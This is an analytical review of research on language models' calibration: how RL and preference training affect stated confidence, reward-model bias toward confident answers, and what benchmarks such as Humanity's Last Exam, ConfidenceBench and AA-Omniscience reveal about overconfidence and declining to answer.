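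Ma and colleagues put more weight on a measure that counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Some of its values are higher than the ordinary calibration error for the same answers, so it must be an average over the overconfident groups alone. Such an average can rise just because mildly overconfident groups drop out of it, so the fall in AUROC is the clearer sign of harm.

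Training on preferences can have a similar effect. If 70 people in 100 prefer one response to another, a model that matched them would give the preferred response y_w 70% of the probability that it gives to the two together. Xiao and colleagues describe a "preference collapse", in which the model goes well beyond the human proportion:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

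Here π is the model's probability for a response to the prompt x, and y_l is the less preferred response. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

The explanation is plausible, but their main experiments give less evidence that the habit spreads than that the models are overconfident and can be corrected. They call the problem universal, yet they deliberately chose four models with notably poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B partly because its calibration was decent.

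### Do reward models favor confident answers?

Both of these mechanisms act on token probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that reward models were a cause of high stated confidence. They took about 3,000 pairs of responses, one good and one bad, and added a random confidence score to the end of each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

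The reward model ArmoRM gave a higher rating to the high-confidence version of the same good response in 97% of 2,973 cases, and to the high-confidence version of the same bad response in 87% of 2,972. When the bad response had a high confidence score and the good one a low score, ArmoRM rated the bad response higher in 59% of 2,952 cases, compared with 8% of 2,968 when neither had a score. A second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, had a much weaker bias, rating the confident version higher about 60% of the time.

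This is good evidence that some reward models favor high stated confidence regardless of quality. It is less clear how much the bias affects the assistants. Leng and colleagues say that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They measured stated confidence on six tests, with and without written-out reasoning, giving twelve comparisons per model. Llama 3 8B's calibration error fell in nine of the twelve, while Mistral 7B's rose in eight, mostly by very little.

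Some of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. On GSM8K with reasoning, Llama's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. Accuracy and calibration error add up to nearly 100% both before and after, as would happen if the model almost always stated the maximum confidence, in which case RLHF would have had little room to raise its confidence further.

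The prompts in that training did not ask for confidence, so the reward model had no confidence scores to favor. Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the simpler prompts did ask for it. For Llama, this version produced a higher calibration error than ordinary RLHF in nine of the twelve comparisons. On a set of professional exam questions with reasoning, the error was 0.550, compared with 0.431. For Mistral, the comparisons split evenly. The bias can therefore pass from a reward model to an assistant, but it did so clearly in only one of two small models.

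### Confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another source of overconfidence, which they call ownership bias. They showed a model a question and a possible answer, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the user's message or in the assistant's own earlier message.

On MMLU, the six open assistants were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a written percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, the only recent commercial model in the study, showed differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The bias also appeared on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without answer options.

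In the main MMLU experiment, the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn. Most of these were answers the model would not have given, so the higher confidence came from where the answer appeared and did not depend on the model having worked it out. The four confidence levels for a question should add up to 100%, but on average they totaled between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the assistant's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

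This is the opposite of what one might expect from sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users. It also suggests a remedy. Putting the model's answer into a user message before asking about it reduced the overconfidence without further training. But confidence fell by a similar amount for right and wrong answers, so most of the benefit again came from lowering confidence overall.

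### One model trained in three ways

The studies so far use different models, tests and measures of confidence, so it is hard to tell which kind of training makes confidence less reliable. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained one assistant, Qwen3-4B, separately in three ways on the same data. They used supervised training on examples of the desired response, reinforcement learning with GRPO, and preference training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model.

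The tests covered seven tasks. For classification and multiple choice, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For trivia and mathematics, it was a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the options.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
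| Preference (DPO) | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

All three versions had a lower calibration error than the starting model. Xie and colleagues point out that for GRPO this came from better accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't improve. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, GRPO raised accuracy by 5.8 points and lowered the calibration error by 4.5. AUROC barely changed, which supports their reading.

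But accuracy can't explain every case. On TriviaQA, GRPO raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, while calibration error fell from 0.255 to 0.191 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.869, so training did make confidence somewhat more reliable on that task.

The supervised version did best by a wide margin, which fits the theory, since supervised training minimizes the same log loss as training on text. The comparison somewhat favored it, though, because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests and included exercises in judging whether an answer was correct. This trained the model's confidence directly under a proper scoring rule, which most supervised post-training doesn't do. The developer had also already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment shows that supervised training can repair such a model, but not what each method would do to a base model.

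Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised training, and one with supervised training followed by DPO. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training caused the miscalibration, but the evidence comes from a single family of small models from 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Zhu and colleagues instead attributed miscalibration to training on instructions and the use of machine-written examples.

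Xie and colleagues also show why the spread of a model's confidence values matters in practice. They let the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the starting model's lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0% or 100%. The same change increased the supervised version's lookups from 2% to 84% of questions, so a user could choose how cautious the system should be by setting the threshold.

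Post-trained models are not always poorly calibrated. GLM-4 9B, another assistant in the same study, had calibration errors between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four classification and multiple-choice tasks, but its error was 0.315 when it judged its own trivia answers.

### Is self-knowledge lost or only badly expressed?

Post-training might destroy a model's information about which of its answers are right, or it might leave that information intact but distort the confidence numbers that express it. Both would raise the calibration error, but losing the information should also lower discrimination, and relabeling the model's confidence would not recover the lost information.

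Recalibration often works well, which supports the distortion explanation. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o mini on 45.7%. After recalibration, GPT-4o's calibration error on new questions was at most 0.048 on every benchmark. Low calibration error alone is weak evidence, since the hypothetical Model A also had none. But across models and benchmarks, rejecting questions below a chosen level of recalibrated confidence also reduced the error rate to roughly the intended level, which requires some ability to discriminate between right and wrong answers.

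The changes in AUROC are mostly small, so the models kept most of their ability to rank their answers. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and DPO lowered it by 0.021. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, GRPO lowered it by 0.047.

Ma and colleagues are more pessimistic, because a small separate network failed to recover good confidence estimates after GRPO, reaching an AUROC of only 0.575. They conclude that the training had distorted the model's internal representation. But the network saw only statistics about the probabilities of the words in each response, and the plain probability of the whole response had an AUROC of 0.749. The failure is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in the separate network than of a loss of information in the model.

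In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that assistants' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. If so, training had preserved the information, and asking for it was enough to recover it. This finding has not held up well in newer small models. Before GRPO, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.435, against 0.311 for its token probabilities. After GRPO, the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.532, barely above chance, while that of its token probabilities was still 0.749. The model had information about its own correctness that its stated confidence hardly reflected. This is strong evidence that the expression of confidence was distorted, although here the distortion was greater in stated confidence than in token probabilities.

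Xiao and colleagues approach the same question through theory. They define a threshold as the accuracy of the most accurate model with no calibration error. They call a model below the threshold "calibratable" because it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. A model above it is "non-calibratable" and must keep some calibration error, which follows directly from the definition. The threshold depends on what current models can learn, so nobody can know it in advance.

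In their experiments, light supervised training on 3,000 exam questions reduced the calibration error of Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B from 0.195 to 0.024 and raised accuracy from 62% to 64%. They conclude that preference-trained models are usually calibratable. Heavier training, which also included the text of the questions, raised accuracy to 83%, but the calibration error was still 0.090 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. They interpret this as a move into the non-calibratable regime.

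The boundary seems to be a limit on this kind of training. Histogram binning can adjust the confidence assigned to a model's chosen answers, however accurate the model is, if there are enough similar questions to learn from. So an accurate model whose own probabilities are hard to calibrate may still be easy to calibrate by adjusting its confidence afterward.

Some methods get confidence from the base model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using a model's pre-trained version to calibrate its post-trained version without changing either. This may be useful, but it can't show whether the post-trained model still has information about when it is likely to be wrong, because the base model could be supplying that information.

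On balance, the evidence suggests that this training distorts how models express confidence and, in some models, modestly reduces the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of the evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers need versions from before and after training, and developers of the leading models rarely publish both. The leading models have also gone through much more reinforcement learning than these experiments used, and Kadavath and colleagues expected that a simple repair might fail under those conditions.

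### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If rewarding correct answers makes models overconfident, developers could also reward calibrated confidence. Leng and colleagues tried this without using known correct answers. In one of their methods, the reward model scores a response with its confidence statement removed. The assistant then receives extra reward for stating high confidence if the score is above the recent average, or for stating low confidence if the score is below it.

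On GSM8K with reasoning, this reduced Llama's calibration error to 0.155, from 0.257 with ordinary RLHF, and slightly raised accuracy. The model stated lower confidence overall, but AUROC rose only from 0.523 to 0.558, so its confidence was still of little use for finding its mistakes.

When a program can check the answers, the reward can use the truth directly. In 2025 Damani and colleagues introduced RLCR, which has the model state a confidence c and adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in its simplest form is

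$$y-(c-y)^2.$$

If the Brier score is subtracted from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is right with probability p and states confidence c has an expected reward of p − p(1−c)² − (1−p)c². This is highest when c equals p, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In principle, it doesn't have to trade accuracy for calibration.

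Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this method and compared it with plain GRPO. The table gives averages for stated confidence on the five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.753 |

RLCR improved both discrimination and the level of confidence. Its AUROC is about the same as that of the token probabilities after GRPO, which is consistent with the model learning to output information it already contained.

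Ma and colleagues argue that such combined rewards reduce accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, RLCR got 32.8% of answers right and GRPO got 40.0%. But RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five tests, and the two where it did worse were AIME sets with only 30 problems each. RLCR also did worse on all three programming tests, so combined rewards may reduce accuracy, but less consistently than the AIME result suggests.

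They attribute the trade-off more to the path of training than to its end point. Right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so an update that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lowering confidence, so the two parts of the reward push the update in opposite directions. They prove this for a model that uses the same parameters for its answers and its confidence.

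With DCPO, the model writes a solution, which is trained only on the reward for correctness, and then states its confidence, which is trained only on the reward for calibration. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128. On MATH-500, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.726 for the token probabilities after GRPO. So, at least in mathematics, this training seems to have given the model new information about its mistakes, as well as teaching it to report the information it already had.

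The calibration reward in DCPO is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. If the target were just whether the solution was right, the expected distance would be

$$p(1-c)+(1-p)c=p+(1-2p)c.$$

This is a straight line in c, the stated confidence, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best to state 100%. Ma and colleagues therefore mix in the share of correct solutions among the eight for the same problem, which gives a steadier target. In practice, the result for the individual solution mattered more. Leaving it out raised the calibration error from 0.128 to 0.209, because the model then had the same target for its right and wrong solutions to a problem. Leaving out the share raised the error only to 0.138, though it also lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

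## Do the most accurate models state the most accurate confidence?

Most of the evidence on the leading models is their stated confidence, and one large public collection of it comes from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert questions. The most accurate models on its leaderboard have much lower calibration errors than the least accurate ones. Higher accuracy would have lowered the error even if the models' confidence had never changed, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that better models are also better at identifying their likely mistakes.

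### How Humanity's Last Exam measures confidence

HLE has 2,500 questions with short answers that are easy to check. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, and about two in five questions are on mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which organized the test with a consortium of contributors, explain how they chose the questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organizers first gave each submission to several leading models. They kept a question with an exact answer only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts met these conditions, and reviewers with graduate degrees selected the final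 set from them.

In response to the prompt, a model gives an explanation, a final answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answer with the official one. The organizers then calculate the RMS calibration error, which squares the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy.

In November 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranked 55 models by accuracy. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, came last with 2.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 89 points. The leader had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39 points.

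### Why the error falls as accuracy rises

The square of the RMS error E has two parts:

$$E^2=(\overline{\text{conf}}-\text{acc})^2+V$$

The first is the squared difference between a model's mean confidence and its overall accuracy. The second, V, is the variance of the gap from one group of answers to another. V can't be negative, so E is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. This puts a ceiling on mean confidence:

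$$\overline{\text{conf}}\le \text{acc}+E$$

The ceiling on average confidence is 2.7 + 89, or about 92%, for GPT-4o and 54.8 + 39, or about 94%, for the leader. The leader answers about twenty times as many questions correctly, but the two models' results are consistent with the same average confidence.

A model that stated 92% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 92 minus its accuracy. The table compares this imaginary model with real ones. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists several of the newer results by model name.

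| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error | Error if it always stated 92% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 92 | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 | 84 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 94 | 70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91 | 51 |
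| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97 | 46 |
| Second-ranked model | 46.5% | 20 | 67 | 46 |
| Leader | 54.8% | 39 | 94 | 37 |

Six of the twelve models, including the first and last on the leaderboard, have errors within two points of the imaginary model's. Among these six, higher accuracy is enough to explain the lower error. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro have errors 9 to 17 points below the imaginary model's, so they were somewhat more cautious.

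The second-ranked model stated much lower confidence than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although the two were almost equally accurate. The second-ranked model's mean confidence was at most about 67%. Gemini's could have been as high as 97%, and it could have been as low as 67% only if the gap between confidence and accuracy had varied enormously from one group of answers to another.

Calibration has not steadily improved at the top of the leaderboard either. In August 2025, the leading model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. Over the next fifteen months, the leader's accuracy rose by 29.5 points, but its calibration error fell by only 11. The upper limit on the leader's confidence, which is its accuracy plus its calibration error, rose from 75% to 94%.

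The leader's mean confidence could be well below this ceiling. If it were 80%, the leader's error could still be 39, provided that the gap between confidence and accuracy varied across groups of answers with a standard deviation of about 30 points. The model would then be far too confident in some groups of answers and roughly right in others.

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Scale, reports the actual mean confidence of four earlier models on HLE, which shows how close they were to the ceiling.

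| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error | Actual mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 | 55% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 57 | 75 | 77% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 80 | 93 | 96% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 | 93% |

The sum was slightly below the true mean confidence each time, by three points at most, so it is a good estimate for these models. It could not be too low if the textbook formula covered every answer, so Scale's calculation must differ a little from that formula. The sum may be a worse estimate for the current leader, because a model that gets half its answers right has more room for its gaps to vary.

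### Less confidence without more self-knowledge

Han and colleagues wrote their study because o3 seemed to be a breakthrough. Its error of 34 was less than half of o1's. Its confidence scores were also spread almost evenly across the scale, while most of o1's were high.

The researchers compared the models with a baseline that kept each model's answers but replaced its confidence with a random number between 0 and 100. For o3, the random numbers had an error of 36, and the model's own confidence was not significantly better. The other three models did significantly worse than random. o3 had reduced its error by stating lower confidence, but when the researchers sorted its answers by confidence, they saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy.

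This baseline is informative about the current leaderboard too. Random confidence has an error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12}+(0.5-\text{acc})^2},$$

which is about 29 points at any accuracy near 50%. (Scale's published baselines are 4 to 6 points lower than this formula gives.) The leader's error of 39 is therefore worse than random numbers would achieve. The second-ranked model, with 20, does better, but it could still resemble the hypothetical Model A, which was calibrated without any discrimination. The leaderboard doesn't include AUROC or the Brier score, which would help to settle this.

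Han and colleagues also tested the four models on GSM8K, the set of school math problems, and each got 96% or 97% right. o3 was too cautious, with a mean confidence of 84% and an error of 24. When the prompt also asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9, though o3 still gave no explanation. A number that depends this much on the wording of the prompt is an unreliable measure of what a model knows about itself.

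Still, all four models stated lower confidence on HLE than on GSM8K, though their confidence fell much less than their accuracy. For o3, mean confidence fell by 29 points and accuracy by 76. For o1, the drops were 7 and 88 points.

### The hard-easy effect

People, too, are overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, in 1977.

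It doesn't require any special bias toward confidence. Suppose that a person's or a model's mean confidence depends on the accuracy of its answers according to

$$\text{conf}=a+b\cdot\text{acc},$$

where b is the change in confidence for each point of change in accuracy. Overconfidence is then a − (1 − b)·acc. If b is less than 1, overconfidence must shrink as questions get easier, and it can turn into underconfidence. The two tests in Scale's study imply a b of about 0.4 for o3 and 0.1 for o1. Confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, and Michael and colleagues regard this as the simplest explanation for a low b. Difficulty lowers accuracy directly but affects confidence only as far as the answerer notices it.

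Their study of eleven models has the clearest evidence of the effect in language models. It found an average overconfidence of 9 points. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, where they did very well, all but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were consistently underconfident. The 9-point average therefore depends on the mix of tests, and a study with more easy questions would have found less overconfidence.

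Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, the test of guessing a person's age at death, to vary only difficulty. Each question gives the person's sex and an age already reached, and sets a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years for the guess. The correct chance for a guess g and a margin r comes from American life tables:

$$p=\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r}S_i\,q_i$$

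S_i is the chance that such a person survives to age i, and q_i is the chance of dying at that age. Michael and colleagues could therefore compare stated confidence with a known probability, without waiting to see whether a guess was right. They could also calculate the best possible score for each question, which gave them an objective measure of difficulty.

The table gives results for six of the models. The last column is the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope near 0 means that confidence fell in step with rising difficulty, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly changed.

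| Model | Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

All six models guessed almost equally well, with accuracy close to the maximum of 56.8%, but their calibration errors differed by a factor of ten, so a model's accuracy was almost no help in predicting its calibration here.

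Stated confidence matched the true chance of being right much more closely in the five models trained to reason step by step than in the six ordinary chat models, with average correlations of 0.94 and 0.48. It isn't clear that reasoning was the cause, because several of the chat models were also smaller or older. LifeEval also makes difficulty unusually easy to judge, because its questions state a margin of error, and guessing within one year is harder than guessing within twenty. Other questions, such as one about hummingbird bones, don't come with a margin of error.

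Newer work has found the hard-easy effect on other tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measured overconfidence in twelve models on a standard and a hard set of tasks. Overconfidence was higher on the hard set for every model, by 12 to 40 percentage points. The GPT model's overconfidence rose from 11 to 37 points, while Claude went from 2.5 points of underconfidence to 20 points of overconfidence.

If b is well below 1, a researcher can make almost any model look overconfident by choosing hard questions, or underconfident by choosing easy ones. A claim that leading models are badly overconfident may therefore depend on which questions the researcher chose.

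### Selecting questions that models fail

HLE's questions are hard by design, but the way the organizers selected them can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If someone keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the same model will state 90% confidence and have an accuracy of zero, which gives it a calibration error of 90 points on the new test.

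In 1991, Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting made a related objection to research on human overconfidence. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person might use the clue that one of them has a team in the top soccer league. This clue usually works, but people who write trivia questions like surprising answers, so they tend to pick pairs for which it fails. Someone whose confidence is right for cities in general will look overconfident on such a quiz. When the three psychologists chose German cities at random, the overconfidence largely disappeared.

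HLE's organizers rejected questions that the models could answer, which is a much stricter filter than a quiz writer's preference for surprising questions. GPT-4o's calibration error of 89 points is about what this filter alone could produce in a calibrated model that is usually right. The HLE results for models of that period are therefore very weak evidence of their calibration on ordinary questions.

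The filter should matter less for later models, which fail on different questions. The current leader gets more than half of the questions right. But some effect probably remains, because different models' mistakes overlap a good deal, as Ashuach and colleagues found in their comparison.

The filter is also more likely to keep questions whose official answer is wrong, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse, cited in an earlier version of the encyclopedia article, suggested that about 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. HLE's organizers partly replicated this finding. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up 18% of the test, so errors at that rate would affect about 5% of all questions. These errors could explain roughly 5 points of overconfidence, or more if other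 subjects have similar problems, but not the leader's 39 points.

One reply to the selection objection is that real users ask hard questions too, but they don't select them the way HLE did. HLE selected questions that were hard for models, while a question that is hard for the person asking may be easy for the model. Users also choose their questions before anyone knows whether the model will get them right. A well-calibrated model can lower its confidence when a question looks difficult, but it will still look overconfident if someone keeps only the questions it got wrong.

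The reply is stronger for some uses. A company might send questions to an expensive model only after a cheaper one has failed, and a person who catches one assistant in an error may take the same question to another. These questions would resemble HLE's, and a stated confidence of 94% would mislead users if only 55% of the answers were right. HLE is a reasonable test of calibration on questions that another model has already got wrong, but a poor guide to how overconfident models are in general.

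Selection also can't easily explain differences between models on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-ranked model had nearly equal accuracy, but their calibration errors were 51 and 20. The main reason to doubt this comparison is that HLE's questions are public. A developer who knows how often models fail on them could train a model to state lower confidence on similar questions, which might not improve its calibration elsewhere.

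### Results on unfiltered questions

The best check is to test the same models on questions that nobody selected for making models fail. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which the first author wrote without help from a language model and kept private. The questions are split equally among calculations, puzzles about physical objects, questions asking for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that are practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

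| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, but the difference between the top models is small. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and their ECE values differ by less than Gemini's own ECE varies between runs.

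Across all fifteen models, the more accurate ones tended to be better calibrated. In the published results, the correlation between accuracy and ECE is about −0.8, or −0.7 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is far worse than the rest. As on HLE, this is partly arithmetic, because a model that is right more often has less room to be overconfident. But models with similar accuracy can still differ a lot in calibration. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are less than two points apart in accuracy, yet 4.5 has twice the calibration error of 4.6.

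The scoring of refusals may also make some models look better calibrated. The researchers scored a refusal or unusable answer as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated because a random guess is right 25% of the time. GPT-5 Nano refused or gave no usable answer on 18.7% of questions, often because it declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so its low ECE of 0.083 comes partly from the scoring rule.

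On the unknowable questions, models often stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right considerably more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. In its thinking mode, the same model had an accuracy of 34.4% and a calibration error of 46 on HLE.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve leading models on chemistry questions. Most were overconfident, and the researchers conclude that making models more capable doesn't solve the problem. But Claude Opus 4.6's average stated confidence matched its accuracy, at 83.8%, and its ECE was only 0.027. The small model Qwen3-8B stated higher confidence, 89.7%, but got only 31.0% of the answers right.

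The three tests let us compare one model's confidence at very different levels of accuracy. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6's mean confidence must have been between 69% and 76%, because the model was underconfident and its mean confidence can differ from its accuracy by no more than its ECE.

| Test | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLE | 34.4% | up to about 80% |
| ConfidenceBench | 76.0% | 69% to 76% |
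| Chemistry questions | 83.8% | 83.8% |

If the HLE figure is close to its ceiling, as it was for the four models in Scale's study, the model was about as confident on HLE, where it was right a third of the time, as on the other two tests, where it was right about four times in five. Depending on the questions, a user would see good calibration or severe overconfidence, and could tell little from the model's stated confidence about which it was. The comparison is only rough because the prompts and settings differed between the tests.

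However, models with low accuracy are not always severely overconfident. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 41% right, but its calibration error was 0.13, almost as low as the 0.12 of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. When it gave the highest confidence rating, the error was 0.05. Some other models were off by 70 to 90 points, mostly when they gave high confidence ratings. The paper suggests that the three best models had extra training that tied confidence to correctness, but this is a guess, because the companies have not published their methods.

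None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026. The HLE leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 with an accuracy of 46.1% but does not report its calibration error. For HLE-Diamond, a newer version of the test, the Scale Labs overview gives Gemini 4 Argon an accuracy of 53.2%, also without a calibration figure.

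## Do the most accurate models decline the questions they would get wrong?

A model can state 40% confidence in an answer and let the user decide what to do with it, or it can make that decision itself by declining to answer. Models with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in how often they decline. OpenAI gave an example in September 2025 using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it released in 2024. The first three columns of the table come from OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the last is calculated from them.

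| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

o4-mini would rank above the newer model on a leaderboard based on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The figures also suggest that gpt-5-thinking-mini was fairly good at declining the questions it would have got wrong. If it would have got 24% right by answering everything, as o4-mini did, then declining lost it 2 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 50 wrong ones. Declining the same number of questions at random would have lost it about 12 right answers and avoided only 40 wrong ones. But o4-mini is a different model, so its accuracy is only a guess at how gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored. Even after declining half the questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong slightly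 more often than right on the rest.

### How AA-Omniscience counts a refusal

For the leading models of 2026, the best public evidence comes from a harder test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, and tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

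Models answer from memory, without a search engine. The prompt instructs them to be clear when they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the response counts as not attempted.

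Out of n questions, let c be the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Accuracy a, the hallucination rate h and the net score are then

$$a=\frac{c}{n},\qquad h=\frac{i}{n-c},\qquad \text{net}=\frac{c-i}{n}.$$

Artificial Analysis multiplies the net score by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and gives the share of these on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or a refusal. Incorrect answers therefore make up h(1 − a) of all questions, which links the three measures:

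$$\text{net}=a-h(1-a).$$

Anyone who knows two of the three can calculate the third.

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. But the penalty isn't in the prompt, so a model can't determine how cautious to be. A model that answers only when it is at least 80% confident will score lower than one that needs only 50%, even if both estimate their chances of being right equally well.

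### Size, general capability and caution

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. The scores were also low partly because the questions were filtered for difficulty. As on Humanity's Last Exam, such a filter tends to keep the questions that models of the time got wrong.

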